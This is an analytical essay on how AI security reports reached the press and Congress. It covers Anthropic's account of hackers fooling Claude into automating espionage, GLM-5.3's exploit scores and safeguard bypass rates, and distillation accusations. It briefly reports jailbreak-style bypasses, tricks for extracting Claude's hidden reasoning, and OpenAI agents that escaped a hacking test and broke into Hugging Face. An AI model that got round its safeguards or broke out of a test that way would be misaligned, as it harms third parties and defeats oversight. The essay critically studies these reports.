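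Anthropic banned the accounts over ten days, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. It acknowledged that it could see only how people used Claude, but thought the case "likely reflects consistent patterns of behavior across frontier AI models". This extended the finding to rivals' models without evidence from them. Anthropic also asked why it kept releasing such models, and answered that defenders need the same abilities. It hoped security professionals would use Claude to detect and disrupt attacks, so the report promoted Claude as well as warning about its misuse.

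### From the report to the first headlines

The Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes* (2025) appeared the next day. Comparing it with Anthropic's two documents repeats, on a small scale, the test that Sumner and colleagues ran on health news.

| | Full report | Public summary | Washington Examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share | 80–90% of "tactical" work | 80–90% of "the campaign" | 80–90% of tactical operations |
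| Successful intrusions | "a handful" | "a small number of cases" | "some" of the targets |
| Claude's mistakes | "frequently overstated findings" and sometimes made up data | "occasionally hallucinated" passwords or claimed public information was secret | not mentioned |
| Anthropic could see only Claude | stated | stated | not mentioned |

The summary was slightly bolder than the report in two places. It described AI's share of "the campaign" rather than of the narrower "tactical work", and it said Claude made mistakes "occasionally" rather than "frequently". The mistakes matter because Anthropic considered them an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, since the hackers had to check whatever Claude claimed to have found. The newspaper kept the report's more careful wording on AI's share of the work but left out the mistakes.

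On the first day, the summary also misstated the speed of the attack as "thousands of requests per second". On November 14 Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second, as the full report had indicated. Reporters who had already used the summary's figure overstated the speed by a factor of hundreds or more.

The *Examiner* wrote that the report "revealed the first documented case" of a largely AI-run attack, and only later quoted Anthropic's more careful "we believe". It included a denial from China's foreign ministry, which said Anthropic had made accusations without evidence, but it quoted no independent security expert. By disclosing that its own product had been misused, Anthropic also gave its opponents material to use against it. Will Hild, who runs the conservative group Consumers' Research, used the incident to accuse the company of promoting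 "woke AI" instead of protecting customers from China.

Some outlets put doubts about Anthropic's claim in their headlines. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* also described cybersecurity critics as "sceptical" in its headline. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reported that experts questioned how autonomous the operation had been.

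### A senator and a scientist

Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, soon responded to the report on social media by calling for tougher regulation of AI, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Murphy was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". He added that Anthropic was scaring people with "dubious studies so that open source models are regulated out of existence", The Stack reported. The models he called open source are more precisely called open-weight models.

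Murphy's reaction fits Gandy's theory, since a senator has even less time than a reporter to investigate a hacking campaign. It is weaker evidence of influence on policy, because his public call for regulation is far from a bill, let alone a law that favors Anthropic.

In his reply, LeCun called the study unreliable and accused Anthropic of having an ulterior motive for publishing it. Security researchers had much to add about the study's reliability.

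### What security researchers couldn't check

The main complaint was that Anthropic's report left out evidence known as "indicators of compromise". These are traces attackers leave behind, such as the internet addresses they used or the digital fingerprints of their software. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explained that investigators usually include them when they publish an account of a break-in. Other organizations can then search their own records for these traces to learn whether the same group attacked them.

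According to The Stack, a security specialist who goes by djnn wrote that the report "smells like bullshit" and that it left out details including the hackers' tools, the kind of information they stole and any way for a defender to recognize an AI agent on a network. A consultant, Kostas T, called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Anthropic named none of the open-source tools that it said were used for much of the hacking.

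Because the report left out traces of the attack, it was less useful to defenders and outsiders could not test it. If several companies had found the same traces in their own records, that would have confirmed at least part of Anthropic's account. Instead, readers had to trust Anthropic about who the hackers were, what they achieved and how much of it Claude did.

Other investigators had recently published more. In October 2025 the security firm Volexity concluded with "a high degree of confidence" that another group, which it believed was linked to China, was using language models. It released technical indicators and explained that it based its conclusion on the pace and variety of the group's campaigns and on some nonsensical decisions that a person would be unlikely to make. Volexity admitted that no single piece of evidence was conclusive. In its threat report that month, OpenAI matched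 hackers' behavior to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques that defenders use to compare cases. Both examples come from The Stack, which was openly hostile to Anthropic, but the contrast is fair.

Critics also doubted that the campaign was as remarkable as Anthropic claimed. Murray, a security researcher at the University of Melbourne, wasn't surprised that a good programming tool could do hacking tasks that resemble programming. The suggestion that the hackers had made Claude work so reliably surprised him more, and he thought Claude's fabrications might explain why the hackers succeeded against so few targets. That is plausible, although a few successes out of 30 may be a good result for spies if the victims are important, which outsiders can't judge because Anthropic didn't name them.

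The company's record made some readers more suspicious. In a 2024 post, Jason Clinton, then its head of information security, claimed that its Opus model could find complex security flaws with simple prompting. The researcher Sean Heelan found that the model had apparently invented both the flaw and the fix in Clinton's example. Clinton responded that he had written the post for "a broad, non-expert audience", according to The Stack.

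Some specialists took the report seriously. In *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China* (2025), Uren accepted its account and argued that AI gives hackers who don't mind getting caught an advantage in speed and scale. Despite his objections, Murray also advised organizations to prepare for attacks of this kind.

### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic's Jacob Klein gave CyberScoop some of the reasons for blaming China. The hackers' infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and their targets matched what he took to be the goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence that he could not share.

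The overlap in infrastructure could be strong evidence, but only people who can compare the records can judge it. Activity that matches office hours and holidays is much weaker evidence. It fits a Chinese government office, but it also fits a private contractor or a criminal group in the same time zone, and a careful intruder could fake it.

None of this supplied the missing indicators. Anthropic wrote in its report that it had shared information with affected organizations, the authorities and industry partners, so some defenders may have received technical details privately. A company can have good reasons to withhold such details, such as protecting victims or an unfinished investigation, but Anthropic gave none in the report. Private sharing also doesn't help organizations that the same group attacked without Anthropic noticing.

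### What later evidence adds

By September 2026 Google was similarly reporting that hackers linked to China had moved from asking AI models for help to using agents that automate large parts of an intrusion, as Morris wrote in *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks*. Some campaigns took less than six hours. China's embassy rejected the allegations.

Google's findings make Anthropic's account considerably more believable. Anthropic had predicted that other attackers would adopt the method, and a competitor with its own security investigators now reports that they have. Critics who considered the whole idea far-fetched look wrong. But other critics had asked for evidence about GTG-1002 itself, and Google's findings can't confirm the 80–90% estimate, the number of successful intrusions or the identity of the hackers in 2025.

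Anthropic also warned that less experienced groups might now be able to carry out large attacks. Google's findings, as Morris described them, concern state-linked hackers, who presumably already had skill and money, so the findings aren't evidence for or against that prediction. OpenAI's October 2025 report described more modest uses of its models, including attackers writing basic prototypes of software for controlling infected computers. OpenAI rated these prototypes as low to middling in sophistication.

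### Why LeCun saw open models as the target

Anthropic accused a state-backed hacking group, not a rival developer. The hackers had used Claude, a closed American model. Anthropic did not mention open-weight models in the report or ask for limits on them, so LeCun's reply would have puzzled any reader who didn't know the industry.

His reasoning is easier to follow with an example of a law that might be written in response to the report. Anthropic said it had spotted suspicious accounts, banned them, improved its filters and warned the victims. It also called for more investment in safeguards "across AI platforms". A legislator could easily turn those steps into duties for every developer. Companies that sell access to closed models could comply, since most of them already do these things, but a developer that publishes its weights could not, because it has no such control over users. Such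 a law could apply the same rules to every company and still make it very hard to release open-weight models.

LeCun also had a stake in this, since Meta had released its Llama models with open weights and he was one of the best-known defenders of the practice. The Decoder reported that he was about to leave the company. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had no open-weight model to protect when he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". This one report is not enough to judge whether the company deserves that charge.

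The case was an odd argument against open-weight models, because the hackers had fooled a closed model with a cover story, and its safeguards did not stop them before they had broken into several organizations. A legislator could reasonably have concluded that closed developers needed stricter supervision. The security researcher known as the Grugq jokingly asked why, if China was doing so well in AI, its hackers had to use Anthropic's model. The question also had a serious side, since Chinese companies were already giving away capable models, and this group had apparently preferred Claude despite the risk that Anthropic would notice.

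Google's later findings are more awkward for LeCun. According to Morris, hackers have begun installing open-source models on cloud networks they have broken into, which lets them avoid commercial services that might monitor them or refuse their requests. Closed developers warn about this weakness of open-weight models, and here there is evidence that attackers exploit it. Stricter monitoring of closed models could therefore push some attackers toward open ones, where no developer could write a report about them.

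## How did one company's test of a Chinese model reach Congress?

Anthropic's espionage report was about misuse of its own closed model, but in September 2026 the company warned about a competitor's open-weight model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai (Zhipu), could build complete cyberattacks much as Claude Mythos Preview could. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview risky enough to release only to selected partners. Less than eight weeks later, the chairmen of two House committees repeated the finding in an official report without naming Anthropic. Z.ai itself had been the first to compare GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's models.

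### Z.ai's launch

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got access first, and the weights went online on August 28.

Z.ai compared its model with Anthropic's and OpenAI's on two tests. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws in software. ExploitBench tests whether it can write an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to attack a program. The table gives Z.ai's figures, taken from KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

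| Test | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai's previous model) | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (exploiting flaws) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |

GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead at finding flaws but more than 20 points behind at exploiting them. Its lead on CyberGym is so small that a second run might reverse it. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says the ExploitBench score combines what the model achieved on each task across three "revisions". This usually gives a higher score than a single run, so the comparison is fair only if the competitors' scores were calculated the same way.

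Some news outlets reported only the good result. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) opened with Z.ai's claim to have beaten Mythos 5 on "a key cybersecurity benchmark". Axios reported both the good result and the bad one. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* cautioned that Z.ai had not overtaken Anthropic or OpenAI more broadly.

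Z.ai presented the model as a benefit to defenders. It said the world needed "an open shield", offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, and claimed that its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws. Z.ai had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, according to both Axios and DeepLearning.AI, but the model's skill at exploiting them went beyond the company's plans. Z.ai's description of the model's hacking ability as "emergent", meaning unplanned, is therefore only partly right.

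A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, believed the delay was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as a reason for holding back weights, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. But it acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

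Calling a product too dangerous to release immediately is also good advertising, and critics often accuse Anthropic of doing it for that reason. Z.ai had investors to impress, and by late June its shares had risen more than 2,000% since they began trading in Hong Kong in January. If the announcement was meant to raise the price further, it failed that day, when the shares fell 3.6%.

### A competitor's warning and a government test

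On August 17, before the weights were public, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded in a post warning that open-weight models with hacking skills at or near the best would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". His evidence was Z.ai's own launch page, which he linked to. Z.ai had presented the same abilities mainly as a help to defenders, but Brockman used them to make a general argument about open-weight models.

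OpenAI sells access to closed models, so it stood to benefit from the warning. But the timing was awkward, because a few weeks earlier OpenAI's own AI agents had escaped from a hacking test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in, closed American models refused to help because of their safeguards, so it used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios.

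CAISI, the US government's testing center, published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17. Fasano and colleagues quoted CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. This is good evidence that the model was a real advance, and CAISI published it 12 days before Anthropic's report, so officials did not need Anthropic to tell them. But the finding does not show that GLM-5.3 matched a leading closed model.

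### How close was GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview?

Anthropic published its report on September 29 under the labels "Frontier Red Team" (the group that looks for dangerous abilities in AI models) and "Policy". The report began with the history of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April as the first model that could by itself build sophisticated exploits from start to finish. Anthropic had expected other models to catch up, and wrote that "those models have now arrived".

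GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), a post on the blog of the web-hosting company Donweb. If Mythos Preview also had 410 attempts, the success rates were 12.2% and 13.7%.

That difference of 1.5 percentage points is well within sampling error. Suppose the two models were equally good and each had a 12.9% chance of success on every attempt, which is their combined average. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is then

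√(0.129 × 0.871 × 2/410) ≈ 0.023,

or 2.3 percentage points. Two equally good models would differ by 1.5 points or more in about half of all such experiments. The 95% confidence interval runs from GLM-5.3 being about three points better to Mythos Preview being about six points better. Anthropic was therefore right to treat the two as similar on this test, though the result doesn't prove that they are equal.

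This calculation assumes that the attempts were independent, but they may not have been. ExploitBench has 41 tasks, and 410 is ten times that, so Anthropic may have given each model ten attempts at each task. In that case, 50 successes could mean that GLM-5.3 solved five tasks every time and always failed the other 36. A test of 41 tasks is much weaker evidence about how the models would compare on other software than a test of 410 separate tasks would be.

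Anthropic's choice of comparison model matters more than the small difference in scores. Mythos Preview was five months old, and Anthropic had since released Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws. Anthropic had a good reason to choose Mythos Preview, which it had treated as the point at which these abilities became dangerous. But a reader who knew only the name "Mythos" could easily conclude that Z.ai had caught up with Anthropic's best model.

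Later tests support this more modest assessment. In October the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated cyberattacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but the leading models did better. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, close to the improvement Z.ai had reported.

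### Were the safeguards compared fairly?

Anthropic also found that attackers using simple techniques could get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against what Anthropic called "safeguarded Claude models". Anthropic concluded that Z.ai, unlike other frontier developers, had released its model "without meaningful safeguards".

The phrase "safeguarded Claude models" suggests that Anthropic's filters and account controls were on. Z.ai said it also screened requests and monitored use, but when someone runs the downloaded model on their own computers, the only safeguard is its training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic was therefore probably comparing downloadable weights with a filtered service.

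This is the right comparison for deciding how much to worry about attackers, because they can download GLM-5.3 but not Claude. The high bypass rates also show that GLM-5.3's refusal training was weak. Even at a 64% bypass rate, an attacker who failed could try again.

But the comparison can't show that Z.ai trained its model with less care than Anthropic did. To find that out, a tester would have to turn off Claude's filters, or test GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's own service with its filters on. CAISI had already pointed out in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards. All open-weight models share this weakness to some degree, so a comparison with American ones would also be useful. Much of the difference that Anthropic attributed to Z.ai's "lax safeguards" comes from the decision to publish the weights.

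Anthropic also acknowledged that the model's abilities "can also benefit defenders". It gave this one sentence after a paragraph about attackers.

### The headlines

News outlets began reporting Anthropic's findings the next day.

*Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026), a Tom's Hardware story, clearly attributed the claim to Anthropic, and the verb "claims" left open whether it was true. But "Mythos-class" extended a result about one older model to the whole Mythos series, and "hacking abilities" is much broader than building exploits in a test. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) was more precise on both points, but "finds" implies that the claim is established.

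The Spanish news agency Europa Press reported in the headline of *Anthropic alerta de las medidas de seguridad del modelo chino GLM-5.3* (2026) that people could get past the safeguards "up to 100%" of the time. This is accurate, but the headline gives only the top of Anthropic's range, not the 64% at the bottom, and doesn't mention that the tests were simulated.

None of the three headlines mentioned defenders. This is weak evidence of bias, because a headline has room for only one or two points, but it shows which part of a safety publication is most likely to reach the headline. Coverage of Z.ai's launch had been more balanced. A Wired story, which ChinaTechNews reposted as *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), reported that the model "could be a gift" for companies that wanted to secure their systems, but also a danger if criminals got hold of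 it. Reporters seem to have followed the emphasis of the company that supplied the news, which was defense for Z.ai and attack for Anthropic, though three headlines and a few articles are too few to establish a pattern.

### The same exaggeration without Anthropic

In June the Wall Street Journal had reported that China had matched Anthropic in cybersecurity. The story was about GLM-5.2 and was not based on a competitor's report.

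Some evidence supported a narrower claim. According to SecureWorld's *Alert*, the security company Semgrep had found that GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Claude Mythos at targeted searches for flaws. Other outlets then broadened the claim. Tech.co's *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model* (2026) opened by saying that China "has finally caught up with Mythos on cybersecurity", although it was more cautious further down.

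Reporters also disagreed about who had made the claim. The Verge attributed it to Z.ai in its headline, *China's Z.ai claims it can match Mythos on cybersecurity*, but to "some researchers" in the text, which limited the claim to certain tasks. The Miami Herald reported that Zhipu had made the claim in a viral post, with no benchmark paper to support it. The Herald added that outsiders couldn't check the claim because they had no access to Mythos.

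Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz both disputed the Journal's story, and later evidence supports them. CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2 in July and found that its cybersecurity ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, an older and less capable model than Mythos Preview. In Z.ai's August figures, GLM-5.2 scored 77.2% at finding flaws but only 24.4% at exploiting them, so matching Mythos at one kind of bug-finding fell far short of matching its overall cybersecurity ability.

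Newspapers can evidently exaggerate a Chinese model's abilities without help from an American company. The story that China is catching up appeals to many people, including Z.ai's shareholders and Americans who want tougher policies on China. Anthropic's September report was better evidence than anything behind the June story, because it gave counts that a reader could check for sampling error. Any readers who came away thinking that China had matched Anthropic's best model may have got that idea in June.

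### The case for open models

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and supports open models, answered the warnings on October 6. He pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release, according to Blanco. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

His argument has some force, because if a freely available model had made serious attacks easy, evidence should eventually appear. But a month is a short time, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, especially if it ran on the attacker's own computers. The lack of known attacks is therefore only modest evidence that the danger is small.

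DeepLearning.AI, another supporter, ended its article by urging developers to "keep the new models coming", because everyone can study, modify and run open-weight models. Lawfare published a different argument, that powerful hacking models are dangerous but governments can't keep them from bad actors. On this view, which is compatible with all of Anthropic's measurements, officials should worry less about safeguards and export bans and more about securing government and private computer systems.

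### The House report

On November 20, two Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of the House Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on China, released the results of a joint investigation. The press release, House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), accused China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its AI models. Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) describes the report as about 50 pages long and based on hearings, classified briefings and agency advisories. The report also covers American companies' use of Chinese models and accuses Chinese developers of copying American ones.

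Anthropic's test appears in the foreword to the report published by the House Committee on Homeland Security. The chairmen wrote that in September "an American frontier AI developer" had found that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits by itself at a level "comparable to Mythos Preview". They called Mythos Preview an American model "deemed too dangerous for general release just five months ...".

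Most of this is accurate. Unlike the Tom's Hardware headline, the chairmen named the right version of Mythos, and "comparable" is a fair description of 50 successes against 56. They left out that both models failed in more than 85% of attempts, though that failure rate offers limited reassurance because an attacker may need only one success.

The foreword's more serious omission is Anthropic's name. Anthropic ran the test, built the model used for comparison and decided that this model was too dangerous for general release. A reader could easily think that two or three separate organizations had done these things, and could not tell that the source of the claim competes with Zhipu. Journalists had at least named Anthropic in their headlines. The chairmen did mention that Zhipu is on the US government's Entity List, which limits what American firms can export to it.

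The next sentence cites a finding by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. The government's finding makes the passage more convincing and deserves more trust than a competitor's, but it ranks GLM-5.3 only against other open-weight models. Because the two claims appear side by side, the government also seems to support the comparison with Mythos Preview.

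The chairmen's claim about safeguards also differed from Anthropic's main finding. Anthropic had reported how often simple techniques got past the safeguards. The chairmen wrote that people could strip them away "for a few thousand dollars in compute", which means changing the model itself so that it no longer refuses. The weakness is real, but it is common to open-weight models, including American ones. The passage omitted Anthropic's remark that defenders could benefit.

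The chairmen then concluded more broadly that Chinese models could no longer be assumed to be "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity. The evidence is mixed. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, so on Anthropic's test the gap was about four months. But Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a broader index from the research group Epoch AI and found that GLM-5.3 was level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. It would be reasonable to worry that a six-month gap is no longer safe, but the gap had not clearly disappeared.

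As an example of actual harm, the chairmen cited South Korea, where hackers had broken into several large banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This supports the general concern about open-weight models and is evidence that the danger isn't purely theoretical, but it doesn't contradict Lambert's narrower point about GLM-5.3.

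### Did Anthropic's test change anything in Congress?

Congress was interested in Chinese models before Anthropic published its test. Garbarino and Moolenaar had opened their investigation in April, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). Their examples of Chinese developers were DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax. They did not name Zhipu, and GLM-5.3 did not yet exist. By September 6 Congress was also advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

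Anthropic's test therefore can't be the reason the committees investigated Chinese AI. But it worked as an information subsidy, giving them a recent and alarming example to put near the front of their report. The chairmen also wrote that they had consulted frontier developers during the investigation, so companies may have influenced the report in private too.

The committees' recommendations only partly match Anthropic's commercial interests. According to Smalley, the chairmen wanted to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, which would remove some cheap competition for Claude. But they also wanted the United States to build up its own open-weight models, and their report's first group of recommendations is titled "Build the American Alternative". If that succeeded, Anthropic would face cheap open-weight competition from American companies, which Congress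 would have much less reason to restrict.

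## How did accusations of copying become a policy issue?

The House chairmen's November report also accused Chinese developers of copying American models. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of this in early 2025. By the end of 2026 the White House, the FBI and the National Security Agency had all made similar accusations, although researchers still disagreed about how much the copying contributed to Chinese models.

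### How distillation works

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then choosing one. After "The capital of Australia is", for example, a large model might give "Canberra" 90%, "Sydney" 7% and all other words 3%. In the original form of distillation, which three Google researchers described in 2015, a smaller "student" model learns to match all of the larger "teacher" model's probabilities. Training adjusts the student to reduce

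−Σ p(w) log q(w),

where p(w) and q(w) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to each word w. The sum is smallest when the two agree. The student learns more this way than from the right answer alone, because it also learns which wrong answers are nearly right.

Nathan Lambert explained in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that a competitor can't do this with Claude or ChatGPT because their developers don't reveal the necessary probabilities. People now use "distillation" for a simpler method. A developer sends the stronger model many prompts, discards the bad answers and trains its own model to imitate the good ones. It can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's answers and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before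 it answers, are especially valuable, so American developers usually show customers only a summary of them.

Much distillation is ordinary practice. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026), Helen Toner, who runs a technology policy center at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, said that Google distills its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. She added that academics also distill commercial models and that most people consider this legitimate. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and said that AI companies generally distill one another's models, according to *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026).

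Distillation breaks the big American providers' terms when a customer uses answers from their models to train a competing model. Anthropic also refuses to sell to companies in China or to their foreign subsidiaries, so a Chinese developer breaks Anthropic's rules by using Claude at all.

Breaking a contract isn't necessarily theft. Sokhansanj argued that copyright doesn't protect text written by a machine, that patent law doesn't fit, and that answers available to any customer are hardly trade secrets. He thought the main American law on computer hacking offered a better case against the false accounts. He acknowledged that the trade-secret argument would be stronger if distillers had obtained complete hidden reasoning, but in July he knew of no evidence that they had. In September Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had obtained it. Claude returns a coded reference in place of its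 full reasoning, and the two companies allegedly saved the reference, opened a new session and tricked Claude into converting it back into text. If Anthropic is right, the word "theft" is easier to defend now than when politicians began using it.

### The accusations

OpenAI began raising the issue of copying privately soon after DeepSeek released R1, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). On February 12, 2026, it sent the House Select Committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work. OpenAI wrote that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had used other companies' routing services to hide their origin, and that employees had written code to automatically collect answers from OpenAI's models, according to a Reuters story in The News.

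Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published the same day, describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce it in languages other than English. Google said its systems had caught the attempt as it happened. It blamed such campaigns on companies and researchers "globally" and did not name a country.

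Google's report did not accuse Chinese companies of distillation attacks, but others soon cited it for that claim. In April, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute cited the report when he told the House Select Committee that Google and other American companies had made the accusation. Toner told the Senate much the same. The claim may well be true, since US agencies later listed Gemini among the models that Chinese companies had copied.

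Anthropic's accusation, published on February 23, was the most detailed. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 79% of the exchanges to MiniMax, 21% to Moonshot and less than 1% to DeepSeek. Anthropic still listed DeepSeek first, and Lambert said this was because it is the Chinese AI company Americans know best.

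Fox News obtained the report before other outlets and opened its story with export controls. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had accused the three companies of violating "corporate law", although Anthropic alleged only that they broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. By June, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) was stating as fact that China was "stealing America's best work", citing Anthropic's accusation as an example.

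Anthropic later reported larger figures. In a June letter to the Senate, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts in about six weeks. In its September threat report, the company accused seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five of them.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
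|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not accused | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure | – |

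The seventh company, SenseTime, had allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic accused MiniMax of using a shell company to resell access to American models so that it could collect the models' answers.

DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July was about 80 times the total Anthropic had reported in February. The counts cover periods that differ too much to rank the companies fairly, and Alibaba's June and September counts overlap, so adding them would double-count.

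### How good is the evidence?

Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, account details and infrastructure, and that other AI companies had in some cases seen the same users. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. This is the strongest kind of evidence Anthropic described because it connects an account to a person, whereas heavy, repetitive traffic shows only that somebody is collecting answers. Anthropic also reported that MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, but many heavy users would switch quickly to a better model.

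As with other threat reports, outsiders have to trust Anthropic about all of this. Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own models' work. It said Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days and saved at least some of the answers for training. That would be a serious deception of Moonshot's customers, but forwarding a request isn't distillation unless the company trains on the answer. The counts therefore measure unauthorized use better than they measure copying.

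The most important support came from the US government on September 8, in a joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the agency responsible for protecting civilian networks (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They can draw on intelligence and several companies' records, and they named StepFun, which Anthropic had not accused, so they weren't simply repeating Anthropic.

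But the advisory contains at least one clear mistake. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had copied a list of American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant DeepSeek's later updates to both models, but the dates would still be wrong. This mistake doesn't disprove the main accusation, but it does make the advisory's details less reliable.

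### Do copied models lose their safeguards?

Anthropic drew two conclusions that its account records could not prove, one of them about safety. In February it wrote that illicitly distilled models were "unlikely" to keep the originals' safeguards, but by September it said that the safeguards "do not transfer".

This is partly true by definition. Anthropic's filters and account bans run on its own systems, and nobody can reproduce them by copying Claude's answers. A student model can learn to refuse from examples of its teacher refusing. But a company that wants Claude's programming skills has little reason to ask it about nerve agents, and would probably delete any refusals it received, so the student would learn few of them.

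Copying doesn't necessarily cause weak safeguards. Developers that don't copy also have to teach their models to refuse harmful requests, and those that do can add this training afterwards. For example, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude to write acceptable answers to questions about dissidents and Communist Party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid censored topics. A company that can do this can also train its models to avoid questions about weapons. GLM-5.3's weak refusals don't show that copying was the cause, since Zhipu may have done too little safety training. Sokhansanj suggested that CAISI study whether distillation transfers safeguards or removes them.

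More worryingly, Anthropic said its own research had found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. If so, a filter that blocks dangerous questions would not prevent dangerous abilities from spreading. Anthropic gave no data in the report, so other researchers would have to repeat the work to check it.

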